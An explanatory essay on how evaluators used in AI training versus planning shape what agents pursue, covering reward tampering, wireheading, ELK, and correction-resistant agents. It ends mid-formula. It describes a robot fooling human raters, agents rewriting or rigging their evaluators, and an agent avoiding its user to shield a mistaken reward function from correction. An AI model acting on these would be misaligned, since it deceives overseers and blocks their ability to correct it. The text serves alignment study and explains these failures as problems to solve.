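# Evaluators in Training and Evaluators in Planning: How Each Shapes What an Agent Wants

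## Two places to use an evaluator

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program that plays chess, a robot arm that sorts parts, or a language model that operates a web browser. Its designers can often recognize the result they want more easily than they can describe it, so they rely on an evaluator, which is anything that scores behaviour, outcomes or plans. An evaluator can be a person who rates videos of a robot, a few lines of code that check who won a chess game, or a neural network that imitates human ratings.

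Designers can use an evaluator during training, when its scores change the agent, or during planning, when the agent consults the scores while deciding what to do. AI safety researchers disagree about how much the choice matters. Some hold that training can give an agent the goal its designers intended, while an agent that plans for high scores will pursue only the scores. Others think both uses have the same problem, because the evaluator makes mistakes in both.

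### Policies, planners and rewards

A policy is an agent's learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Some agents also have a planner, which generates possible courses of action, predicts their results and picks one. An agent whose network maps camera images directly to steering angles has a policy but no planner.

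The reward signal is the number that an evaluator outputs during training. Reinforcement learning methods use this number to change the agent's parameters by trial and error. Since the effects of an action may arrive late, these methods usually work with the total reward over time and often give later rewards less weight. Many also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. A chess position in the middle of a game brings no reward, because nobody has won yet, but it can have a high value.

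Researchers in this field often call reward the agent's goal. The "reward hypothesis" is the general version of this idea, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical study of when this holds, distinguishes two situations that the hypothesis does not. In the first, the agent itself holds the preferences, while in the second, a designer holds them and sends a separate agent a learning signal that reflects them. The formal treatment allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. The disputes about evaluators concern the second situation, and they get difficult where the designer observes too little to judge correctly.

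An object-level goal is about the world itself, for instance that diamonds exist. A goal about evaluations is about someone's judgment of the world, for instance that an inspector rates the diamond supply highly. As long as the inspector judges correctly and nobody can deceive her, an agent with either goal makes diamonds, so you can't tell from its behaviour which goal it has.

### Scores that change the agent

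In training, the agent acts, the evaluator scores what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. (The formula for one such adjustment, the policy gradient, came up in the 2022 debate.) The cycle repeats, often millions of times.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known version, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The robot began by moving randomly. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The system used these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would score behaviour, and then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward model's scores. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, while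 the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but a robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

So the person judged only a small fraction of what the robot did. DeepMind (2017), which developed the method with OpenAI, says a human has to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. Once training ends, the person can stop judging and the engineers can delete the reward model. The robot still does backflips because the scores have already shaped its parameters.

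*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, using only rewards and no examples of correct actions. They then measured how close the resulting behaviour came to several known decision rules. When the reward was for the final outcome, behaviour came closest to a planner that works out the best course of action for that outcome. When each step was rewarded singly, behaviour came closest to a rule that considers only the value of the next piece of information. The scoring scheme had changed how the network made decisions as well as which answers it gave. However, the researchers compared behaviour only with the rules on their list, and a match in outward behaviour doesn't show whether the network computes anything like those rules internally.

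### Scores that the agent consults

Using an evaluator in planning doesn't require changing the agent. The planner generates several courses of action and predicts where each would lead. A grader, meaning an evaluator that scores plans before the agent carries them out, gives each one a number. The agent carries out the highest-scoring plan, or just its first step, and then plans again. Chess programs have long worked this way. They look ahead along many lines of play, score the position at the end of each, and make the move that leads to the best-scoring position.

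The planner therefore needs the grader for every decision, because without it the planner has no basis for preferring one plan to another. The backflipping robot, by contrast, performs just as well after its evaluator is removed.

*VPFlow* (2026) is a current example of an evaluator used in planning. It presents a method for reaching goals in which a planner imagines trajectories using a learned model of its surroundings and scores them with learned values. In one experiment, the researchers kept the trained network and planner settings the same within each dataset and varied only the rule for scoring imagined trajectories. One rule uses the predicted value of the final state. Another checks whether the trajectory passes through a high-value state at any point. The researchers preferred a third, generalized advantage estimation, which adds up how far each imagined step improves on the value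 predicted before it. Any difference in behaviour between these runs therefore came from the scoring rule used at the moment of decision.

An identity in the method links this sum to the total reward. *VPFlow* points out that the identity holds for arbitrary value estimates, while the planner's performance depends on how accurate the model and the values are. Planners generally depend on accuracy in this way, because the search procedure maximizes a bad estimate as thoroughly as a good one.

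### The diamond and the photograph

Suppose that an agent should make diamonds, and that its evaluator receives only images from one camera. The agent has three options.

| Course of action | True value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mine a diamond | 1 | 0.9 |
| Put a photograph of a diamond before the camera | 0 | 1.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The real stone scores slightly below the maximum because it is dusty and sits at the edge of the frame. The photograph is sharp and well lit.

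When the evaluator is used in planning, it acts as a grader. The planner generates all three plans, predicts the camera image each would produce, and passes the images to the evaluator. The evaluator scores them 0.9, 1.0 and 0, so the agent puts up the photograph. No diamond exists at the end, even though every component worked correctly. The predictions and the comparison were right, and the planner may even have correctly predicted that there would be no diamond. That prediction didn't affect the choice because the score depends only on the image.

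The grader is also better than this outcome suggests. It underrates mining by only 0.1, scores doing nothing correctly, and ranks those two plans in the right order. Designers who tested it on just those two would probably be satisfied. But it overrates the photograph plan by a full point, which puts that plan above mining. If the planner had never generated the photograph plan, the agent would have mined. If the designers find the trick and push its score below 0.9, the agent will mine again until the planner generates another worthless plan that scores above 0.9.

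Variants of this set-up are a standard problem in AI safety, called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). *Core assumptions of ELK* quotes the usual story, in which a building full of sensors and actuators protects a diamond from thieves. In the version in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*, one network predicts future video frames from the vault's video stream and a plan for its actuators, and a planner searches for plans after which the video should still show the diamond. A plan that puts a screen with a picture of a diamond in front of the camera would pass that test. The predicting network may well represent the screen's presence, and the ELK problem is how to extract such facts so that a human can judge the plan by more than the video. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat this as a question about honesty,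 asking whether designers can get an AI system to report its beliefs accurately on matters hidden from the person who asks.

Now suppose the designers use the same flawed evaluator in training, and the agent happens to try only mining and idling. Mining brings a reward of 0.9 and idling brings 0, so the learning algorithm makes mining more likely. After training, the designers remove the evaluator, and the agent keeps mining diamonds.

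Training's advantage here depends on the agent never having tried the photograph. If it had done so during training, it would have received 1.0, more than it ever received for mining, and the algorithm would have started to shift the policy towards photographs. Something very similar happened when OpenAI used human judgments to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and this fooled the human evaluators. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. A trained policy is therefore exposed only to the evaluator's errors about things the agent did during training, while a planner is exposed to errors about every plan it can generate.

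The remaining case is a policy that mined throughout its training and discovers the photograph afterwards. Its reward record shows only 0.9 for mining and 0 for idling, which fits several kinds of agent. An agent that pursues diamonds would walk past the photograph. An agent that pursues camera images of diamonds would put the photograph up, and so would one that pursues high scores, provided it believes the evaluator is still running. The policy might also have no real goal, only a habit of digging wherever the ground looks a certain way. In that case it would ignore the photograph, and it may keep digging long after the diamonds have run out. We can't tell from the record which kind of agent the policy is, because they all behave the same way in the situations it covers.

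In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner generalizes from this gap, arguing that reward shapes the computations inside an agent but need not become what the agent pursues. The pseudonymous contributor cfoster0 offers a comparison in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research). A monk may be able to work out that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding, but whether he takes them depends on the goals that drive him, and the thought alone does not give him the goal of taking them.

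Thane Ruthenis, in a discussion with cfoster0 on the same forum, argues the opposite. He says each further training situation adds information about what the training rewards, so more varied training is compatible with fewer goals, and in the ideal limit with only one. He grants that real training falls short of that limit. In the diamond example, more varied training would sooner or later include the photograph. The evaluator gives the photograph a score of 1.0, so if Ruthenis is right that variety narrows the possible goals, including it would favour the pursuit of scores over the pursuit of diamonds.

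### How an agent thinks, and how it came to think that way

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from conflating how an agent's thinking is organized with how it came to be organized that way. cfoster0 drew this distinction in late 2022, in a debate over agents whose final aim is to get high grades for their plans.

The question of organization is about what happens inside the agent when it decides. It may generate plans and choose the one a grader scores highest, compare plans by how many diamonds it expects from each, or not plan at all. Elsewhere, cfoster0 lists some forms a trained agent's motivation could take, such as a reflex agent, a bundle of competing control loops, or a hierarchy of subagents. The question of origin is about which situations the agent met, which scores the evaluator gave, and how the learning algorithm used them.

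Knowing whether an agent was trained with an evaluator does not settle whether it plans with one, or vice versa. Programmers can write a planner and its grader by hand, as they did for the older chess programs, or obtain the grader's numbers from training, as in *VPFlow*. The backflip robot's training relied on a human evaluator, but the finished policy may simply compute the movements of a backflip, without any representation of that person's approval.

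Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher on the other side of that debate, accepted the distinction but replied that both halves matter. Showing that it is a bad idea to organize an agent around a grader does not show that the alternative is better. That also requires explaining how training would produce an agent that pursues diamonds when the evaluator used to train it can mistake a photograph of a diamond for a real one.

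## 2011–2021: from maximizing reward to scoring predicted outcomes

The first formal work on this problem left training aside. Researchers wrote an equation for what the agent maximizes, assumed that the agent plans almost perfectly, and worked out what it would do. Real agents are harder to analyze, because engineers train them and can't directly see what they end up pursuing. But an equation shows exactly where the evaluator enters the decision, and a small change in where it enters can change what the agent does.

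### Two ways to plan with an evaluator

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) asked how designers could give acceptable goals to machines far more intelligent than people. He worked with variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an extremely capable agent would do with a given goal.

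The agent acts in steps, and its interaction history $h$ is the record of everything it has done and observed so far. At step $k$ it considers an action $a$ and the complete histories $h'$ that could follow, up to a final step $m$. In slightly simplified notation, Dewey's reward maximizer chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a)\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

$P(h' \mid h, a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the complete history $h'$ if it takes action $a$ after history $h$. The terms $r_k$ to $r_m$ are the rewards in $h'$ from now until the end, and "arg max" picks the action for which the whole sum is largest. Rewards reach the agent as part of its observations, as images and sounds do. Everything else in a history matters only because it makes rewards more or less likely.

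Dewey concluded that reinforcement learners "by definition, act to maximize their expected observed rewards" and that their designers have no way to give them a different final goal. A weak agent may serve people because that is the best way to get rewards from them. Dewey did not expect this to last once agents reach human intelligence, since a capable agent can take over the source of the rewards. (Alex Turner attacked the words "by definition" in 2022, and Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with him on that point.)

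Dewey's alternative is the observation-utility maximizer. It makes the same predictions but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function $U$, which takes in a complete history and returns a number:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a)\,U(h')$$

The designers supply $U$, and the agent applies it to each history that it imagines.

Demski explained the difference by imagining that the designers put their evaluator in a box that takes in observations and outputs a number. A reward maximizer learns to predict the box's output and plans to make that output high. If it can modify the box, or swap it for one that always outputs the maximum, it will predict a high output from doing so and go ahead. The fix is to have the planner instead run each predicted future through the current box and pick the future with the highest score. The current box also scores futures in which the agent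 has modified it, so the modification doesn't raise their scores.

He compared this to the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is a city" uses the word to talk about a place, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word. The reward maximizer's aim mentions the evaluator, because the aim is to maximize whatever function turns out to be in the box. The observation-utility agent instead uses the function to compare futures.

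Early readers of Dewey's paper doubted that observation-utility maximizers differ from reward maximizers at all. One objection was that you can turn any observation-utility maximizer into a reward maximizer by defining the reward at the last step as the value of $U$. Another was that some hardware has to compute $U$, so a clever enough agent would always have an incentive to alter it. Dewey replied to the first that rewards in his framework come from the environment, so defining a quantity computed inside the agent as a reward doesn't make it one. He replied to the second that the agent picks actions that lead to futures with a high value under $U$, and altering $U$ doesn't normally lead to such a future. The agent isn't trying to raise the number the hardware will later produce. The replies hold as long as $U$ assigns no value to the alteration itself.

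We can show the difference by giving the agent in the diamond example a fourth option, which is to rewrite the evaluator so that it outputs 100 whatever the camera shows.

| Course of action | True value | Score from the present evaluator | Predicted output after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine a diamond | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Put a photograph of a diamond before the camera | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
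| Rewrite the evaluator to output 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A reward maximizer ranks plans by the last column, so it rewrites the evaluator. An observation-utility agent ranks them by the third column. It gives the rewriting plan 0, because the camera image would still contain no diamond and the present evaluator scores such an image 0. It puts up the photograph instead, which scores 1.0.

So scoring with the present evaluator removes the motive to tamper and leaves the evaluator's errors in place. The first half of that result is worth having. Demski pointed out that designers who keep the reward maximizer will constantly struggle with its incentives. They can punish tampering or warp the agent's beliefs so that it thinks tampering is impossible, but they are working against the agent's own aim the whole time. With the other design they need none of these patches. (Whether an agent that settles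 on the photograph in this way is really after high scores was one of the questions in the dispute of late 2022.)

### Agents that control their own observations

The photograph is an example of a problem that researchers had described formally by 2011. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions has one part that affects the world and another that is a small program for the box, which can turn the world's output into any observation the agent chooses. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

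Ring and Orseau considered four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they value and in how they weight the future. They offered informal arguments, which they distinguished from proofs, about which of the agents would use the box:

- The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which is part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches a goal, and the sooner the better. But the test for having reached the goal looks only at observations, so the agent programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that passes.
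- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next observation. It has the box output something easy to predict and shuts out the world, which might surprise it.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It has little to learn from a sequence it wrote itself, so it won't use the box consistently.

The agents don't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to there being a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Its expected reward from using the box is at least $p$, since the box gives the full reward of 1 if it exists. Its expected reward from not using the box is at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes that a world without a box would give full reward. The agent will therefore use the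 box if $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is one half, this threshold is two thirds.

Once the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to control its reward, only a change to the agent itself can lower that reward. Ring and Orseau worked through a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with one that always receives zero reward. In that case, the best reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

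The goal-seeking agent is the most relevant to Dewey's proposed fix because it has no reward signal to tamper with. It is an observation-utility maximizer, since it applies a fixed test to predicted observations, but it still deludes itself by manipulating what it observes. It could do this easily by putting a photograph in front of its camera.

A utility function over complete histories doesn't have to fail like this, because a history also contains the agent's actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if some fixed course of behaviour reliably does the task, some history-based reward function avoids the problem. That function rewards the agent only for following that course. They conceded that this is useless in practice, since designers who already know the right behaviour could program it directly.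 Designers want a function that rewards success however the agent achieved it.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its interactions, and then compute utility from that model. In the diamond example, a model-based utility function checks the model for a diamond instead of the image, so the photograph plan scores 0 if the planner knows that it yields no diamond. The paper gave two examples of agents that avoid self-delusion this way. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), compared the idea to Hibbard's own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that the drug would stop him from valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now.

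However, designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't point to the part of the model that represents diamonds. Hibbard proposed stating the utility function as specifications that the agent later matches to structures in the model. These specifications build in assumptions about the environment, and he said the approach would fail in arbitrary environments.

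A utility function can also stop matching the predictive model it was written for. Everitt and colleagues give a small example in which one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function written for one would reward the opposite behaviour under the other. They showed that an agent can lack any incentive to tamper with its predictive model. The link between states and beliefs then stays stable, but someone still has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge later took up much the same difficulty for neural networks.

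The model could also be wrong. Hibbard replied that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems than wireheading, like the person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but it works less well for a model that is accurate nearly everywhere, because the planner's search will tend to find the few remaining errors. Demski similarly asked how an agent without a perfect model could avoid every "generalized" delusion box.

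### Learning the utility function

Hibbard's agent and Dewey's observation-utility maximizer both need someone to write the utility function. This is easy for chess, but nobody knows how to do it for most of what people care about.

Dewey's third agent, the value learner, is meant to do without a finished utility function. The designers give it a pool of candidate functions and a rule for judging from experience which of them is right:

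$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P_1(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid h')\,U(h')$$

$P_1$ is the agent's probability for each complete history, as before. $P_2(U \mid h')$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything that happens in $h'$. The inner sum averages the utilities that the candidates in the pool assign to $h'$, weighting each candidate by $P_2(U \mid h')$.

*Value learners and wireheading* points out that a value learner is an observation-utility maximizer with a more complicated $U$. The inner sum takes in a complete history and returns a number, so it is itself a utility function over histories. The agent therefore has a single fixed aim and no reason to alter it, even though its goal seems to change as it learns. This is only partly reassuring, because whether the aim is a good one depends entirely on $P_2$. If $P_2$ treats a person's signature as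 proof that she approves, the agent scores well in histories where it forges the signature.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, worked this problem out with a value learner whose evidence is reward. In their model, the agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. A person (the "principal") observes the state and issues a reward equal to its true utility. The agent may not receive that number, because its own action may have rigged the sensor that reports it. What it receives is the observed reward $r$. The value of an action is

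$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\,u(s)$$

$B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ there, taking into account any rigged sensors. $C(u \mid s, r)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, given that state $s$ came with reward $r$, and $u(s)$ is the utility that $u$ assigns to $s$.

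With no further restriction, this agent is equivalent to a reward maximizer. When it observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate function that doesn't assign exactly $r$ to $s$. The average utility of the state therefore equals the observed reward, whatever caused the sensor to report it, and the formula reduces to expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can reach a neutral position or lose, and can set its sensor to report any reward. The agent considers two possible utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but the true one assigns −1 to losing and the false one assigns +1. The agent initially gives the true function a probability of 2/3 and the false one 1/3. Its best plan is still to lose on purpose with the sensor set to report 1. The evidence will then fit only the false function, which values losing at 1,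 while the neutral position would have been worth 0. The agent achieves this by controlling the evidence it learns from, without changing its utility function or its learning rule.

Their remedy is a constraint on which actions the agent may consider. Let $C(r \mid s)$ be the total probability of all the candidate functions that assign $r$ to state $s$. The agent may take an action only if, for every state that could result and every reward,

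$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The rewards the agent expects to observe have to match the rewards it would expect from its current beliefs about what is valuable. Losing with the sensor stuck at 1 fails this test, because the agent would be certain to observe 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to the function that gives losing a value of 1.

Under the constraint, the expected effect of an action on the agent's beliefs about utility is zero, and the value of an action becomes

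$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

where $C(u)$ is the probability that the agent gives to $u$ before acting. The observed reward has dropped out. For chess, losing now comes to 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position's 0. The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where the decision to look shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

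Designers don't have to list which actions count as wireheading to apply the constraint. They only need to query the agent's own beliefs. Everitt and Hutter also tested the constraint in a toy world of 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: accurate, sign reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. A plain reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent formed its beliefs about ten candidate utility functions from two states where the sensor was accurate. In most settings, the constraint allowed only actions that left the sensor accurate.

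This is a small demonstration of a theorem about one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter called it a tentative starting point. The theorem assumes that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree wherever the sensor reports accurately, and they left open how to guarantee this in a realistic agent. It also assumes that the principal sees the true state and values it correctly, so errors can arise only as the reward passes from her to the agent. The evaluator in the diamond example is less reliable, because it gives a photograph a score of 1.0 even when nobody interferes with its report.

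### When the evaluator is a person

Demski called the problem that observation-utility agents solve the easy problem of wireheading. It is easy because the designers have the evaluator as a program that the agent can run on imagined futures. The hard problem arises when they don't have such a program, for example when they want the agent to satisfy a particular person. An agent that plans for her future satisfaction has reason to make her easy to satisfy, by deceiving or drugging her, and it has no copy of her judgment to run on each plan beforehand. Demski did not think that uncertainty about the utility function was enough to fix this, or at least it wasn't obvious to him how to set up the uncertainty correctly.

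He saw the same use/mention confusion here on a larger scale. We have some idea how to build an agent that maximizes a quantity we have labelled "human values", but much less idea how to build one that maximizes human values themselves. One design change removes the bad incentives in the easy problem, but he knew of no equivalent change for the hard problem.

Approval-directed agents, proposed by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, are one attempt to find it. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Demski described this as turning the hard problem into the easy one by treating the human as the evaluation box. The agent relies on her judgment of the action itself, rather than inferring what she wants and then trying to bring it about. Drugging her so that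 she will be pleased tomorrow doesn't earn a high rating if she would disapprove of the drugging now.

The approach has two obvious weaknesses. First, the agent has to predict her ratings, and its predictor can be wrong, like any learned evaluator. Second, her judgment is only as good as her understanding of the action. If she would still mistake the photograph for a diamond after long thought, an approval-directed agent will put up the photograph.

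Demski also found that the easy problem, in which the agent knows its utility function and can compute it, can turn back into the hard one. This can happen when the function is too difficult to compute, such as one that values whatever an imaginary version of human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The agent can't simulate that society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. Suppose it realizes that the society would probably simulate the real world to understand what it is deciding about, and that the simulation would contain an exact copy of the agent, which could break out and take over the deliberations. The agent and its copy run the same program, so they make the same decisions. By choosing to take over, the agent would determine its own utility function and could make it trivially easy to satisfy.

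The story is far-fetched, but it shows how an agent can use its utility function in the approved way throughout and still gain control over it, because its decisions correlate with facts it is uncertain about. Demski tentatively proposed that the agent should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as though it could affect only the real world. He noted that this resembles causal decision theory, in which an agent counts only what its actions cause. He also expected some part of this picture to be wrong.

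### Evaluators that change

Designers usually want to be able to correct an evaluator after deployment, but this brings back a version of Demski's problem because the agent can then influence the corrections. Everitt and colleagues, who studied this case in detail, say that an agent tampers with its reward function if it rewrites the program that computes reward or interferes with the feedback that updates the program. Both could happen in practice. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code inside the game by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use such a bug to set its own score.

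They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each state depends only on the previous state and action. Unlike in the standard model, the reward function can change. At step $t$ the world is in state $S_t$, and the current reward function has parameters $\Theta_t$. The agent observes the reward $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, but the designers want it to maximize $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ are the parameters they intended. The agent's actions and the user's corrections can both change $\Theta_t$ from one step to the next.

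To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An action $A_1$ can raise the next reward $R_2$ in two ways:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, by changing the world
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, by changing the reward function

The designers want the agent to use only the path through the world. If the diagram has no path from an action through the reward function to what the agent maximizes, then tampering with the reward function cannot serve the agent's aim. Even if such a path exists, the agent may have nothing to gain from tampering.

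Their running example is a grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, set the agent's reward for each rock and each diamond in the area. They start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the parameters. Two other tiles represent the parameters, and stepping on one flips that parameter's value.

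An ordinary reward maximizer sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. The alternative that Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimization goes back to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and it is the observation-utility idea adapted to a changing evaluator. At step $k$, the agent simulates possible futures and scores every one of them with the parameters in force now. The quantity it maximizes changes from

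$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

This alone doesn't determine what the agent will do, because its future self will score plans with whatever parameters it has then. It may haul rocks to the goal area, receive a correction, and then haul them out again. One version of the agent predicts when it plans that a corrected successor would work against its present aim, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. The other version plans as if it would make all later decisions with its present parameters, and ignores how a correction would change its behaviour.

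| Agent | How it scores the future | Behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | With the parameters that will be in force at each step | Sets both parameters to +1, collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward agent that anticipates changes | With the present parameters, expecting its successors to use later ones | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, collects rocks |
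| Current-reward agent that ignores changes | With the present parameters, as if it would stay in control | Leaves the parameter tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, ends up collecting diamonds |

Scoring outcomes with the present evaluator does not necessarily make an agent safe. The agent that anticipates changes has no interest in inflating its reward, but it protects a mistaken reward function from the one person who could fix it. The agent that ignores changes ends up doing what the user wants, but partly by luck, because its direct route happens to cross the user's tile. It wasn't seeking correction, so if the user had been in a far corner, it would presumably have gone on collecting rocks.

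Which version is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about losing the ability to change it. Ordinary training methods may already favor one version. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that estimates an action's value from what the agent will actually do next, anticipate changes to the reward function. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may ignore them.

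The guarantees also rest on assumptions that could easily fail. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must reward only states of the world, not its own state. For the agent that anticipates changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to see how the user reacts.

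A more ambitious option is to let the agent treat corrections as evidence, as a value learner does, while preventing it from steering what it learns. Everitt and colleagues describe two such designs. A direct learner tries to maximize the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which it can't observe but learns about from the user's input. On the grid, if it knows it can trust the user, it walks to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. A counterfactual agent maximizes the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Manipulating the user in reality can't change what the user would have said in that hypothetical case.

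Both designs make the agent value information, which is mostly what designers want but might lead it to interrogate the user by force. A direct learner also needs a rule for how the user's behaviour reflects her wishes. If the designers get that rule wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent can learn from experience how behaviour relates to wishes, but only if the same mechanisms govern people's responses in the real and hypothetical cases.

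All these designs deal with what an agent plans for. Everitt and colleagues mention a related technique for training, called decoupled feedback. Normally an agent receives feedback on the action it performs, so if the action corrupts the feedback, the corruption reinforces the action. With decoupled feedback, the agent performs one action and asks for feedback on another, which it draws independently.

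For example, an agent might choose between working, which a supervisor would rate 1, and tampering, which she would rate 0 but which adds 10 to whatever feedback comes back. With ordinary feedback, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled feedback, the supervisor rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent is performing. If the agent performs each action half the time, a question about working receives an answer of 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and a question about tampering receives 0 or 10, for an average of 5. The corruption raises both averages equally, so working still leads by 1, as it does in the supervisor's honest ratings. The method fails if the agent can corrupt the answers selectively, for example by adding 10 only when the question is about tampering.

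In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind developed this into a family of training algorithms called decoupled approval. "Approval" means the supervisor's rating covers the whole value of an action, including its later consequences, so the agent doesn't have to add up future rewards that it might corrupt. They showed that for a natural class of corruptions, these algorithms give the agent the right incentives at each training step and at the end of training. They also reported that the algorithms scale to complex simulated 3D environments where the agent can tamper with its feedback.

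Decoupling protects the supervisor's judgment from corruption on its way to the agent, but like the planning designs, it takes that judgment as given. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave open how to specify a good reward function. For example, an agent that asks the diamond evaluator about the photograph while taking a different action will still receive a score of 1.0, higher than the 0.9 for mining.

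## 2022: reward as a cause of goals, not their content

The formal models of 2011 to 2021 began with an agent whose aim someone had written down. For reinforcement learners, Dewey took that aim to be reward by definition. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in July 2022, rejects this starting point for agents that engineers train. Past rewards helped to set a trained network's parameters, but the network contains no explicit instruction to maximize reward. What it now pursues, if anything, depends on how those rewards shaped its parameters.

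### Two claims about reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is a person who would choose the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The test depends only on choices, so an agent can meet it without any internal representation of reward. In the diamond example, a reward optimizer would choose a photograph that scores 1.0 over a real diamond that it must mine while the evaluator is switched off.

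*Reward is not the optimization target* predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (where the policy is a neural network) will not come to value reward for its own sake as their main aim. Turner also thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as a utility function. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are, whereas reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to change a network.

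The claim about what reward is could be true and the prediction still false. Turner himself treats them differently. He says the prediction might depend on the learning algorithm, while the other claim holds for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local changes to the agent. A note he added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy without learning to predict the results of its actions. (Agents that do predict and plan face a separate objection, and Turner later revised some of his views on pretrained language models.)

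### One update by hand

The simplest policy-gradient method is called REINFORCE. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward, the algorithm changes the parameters like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

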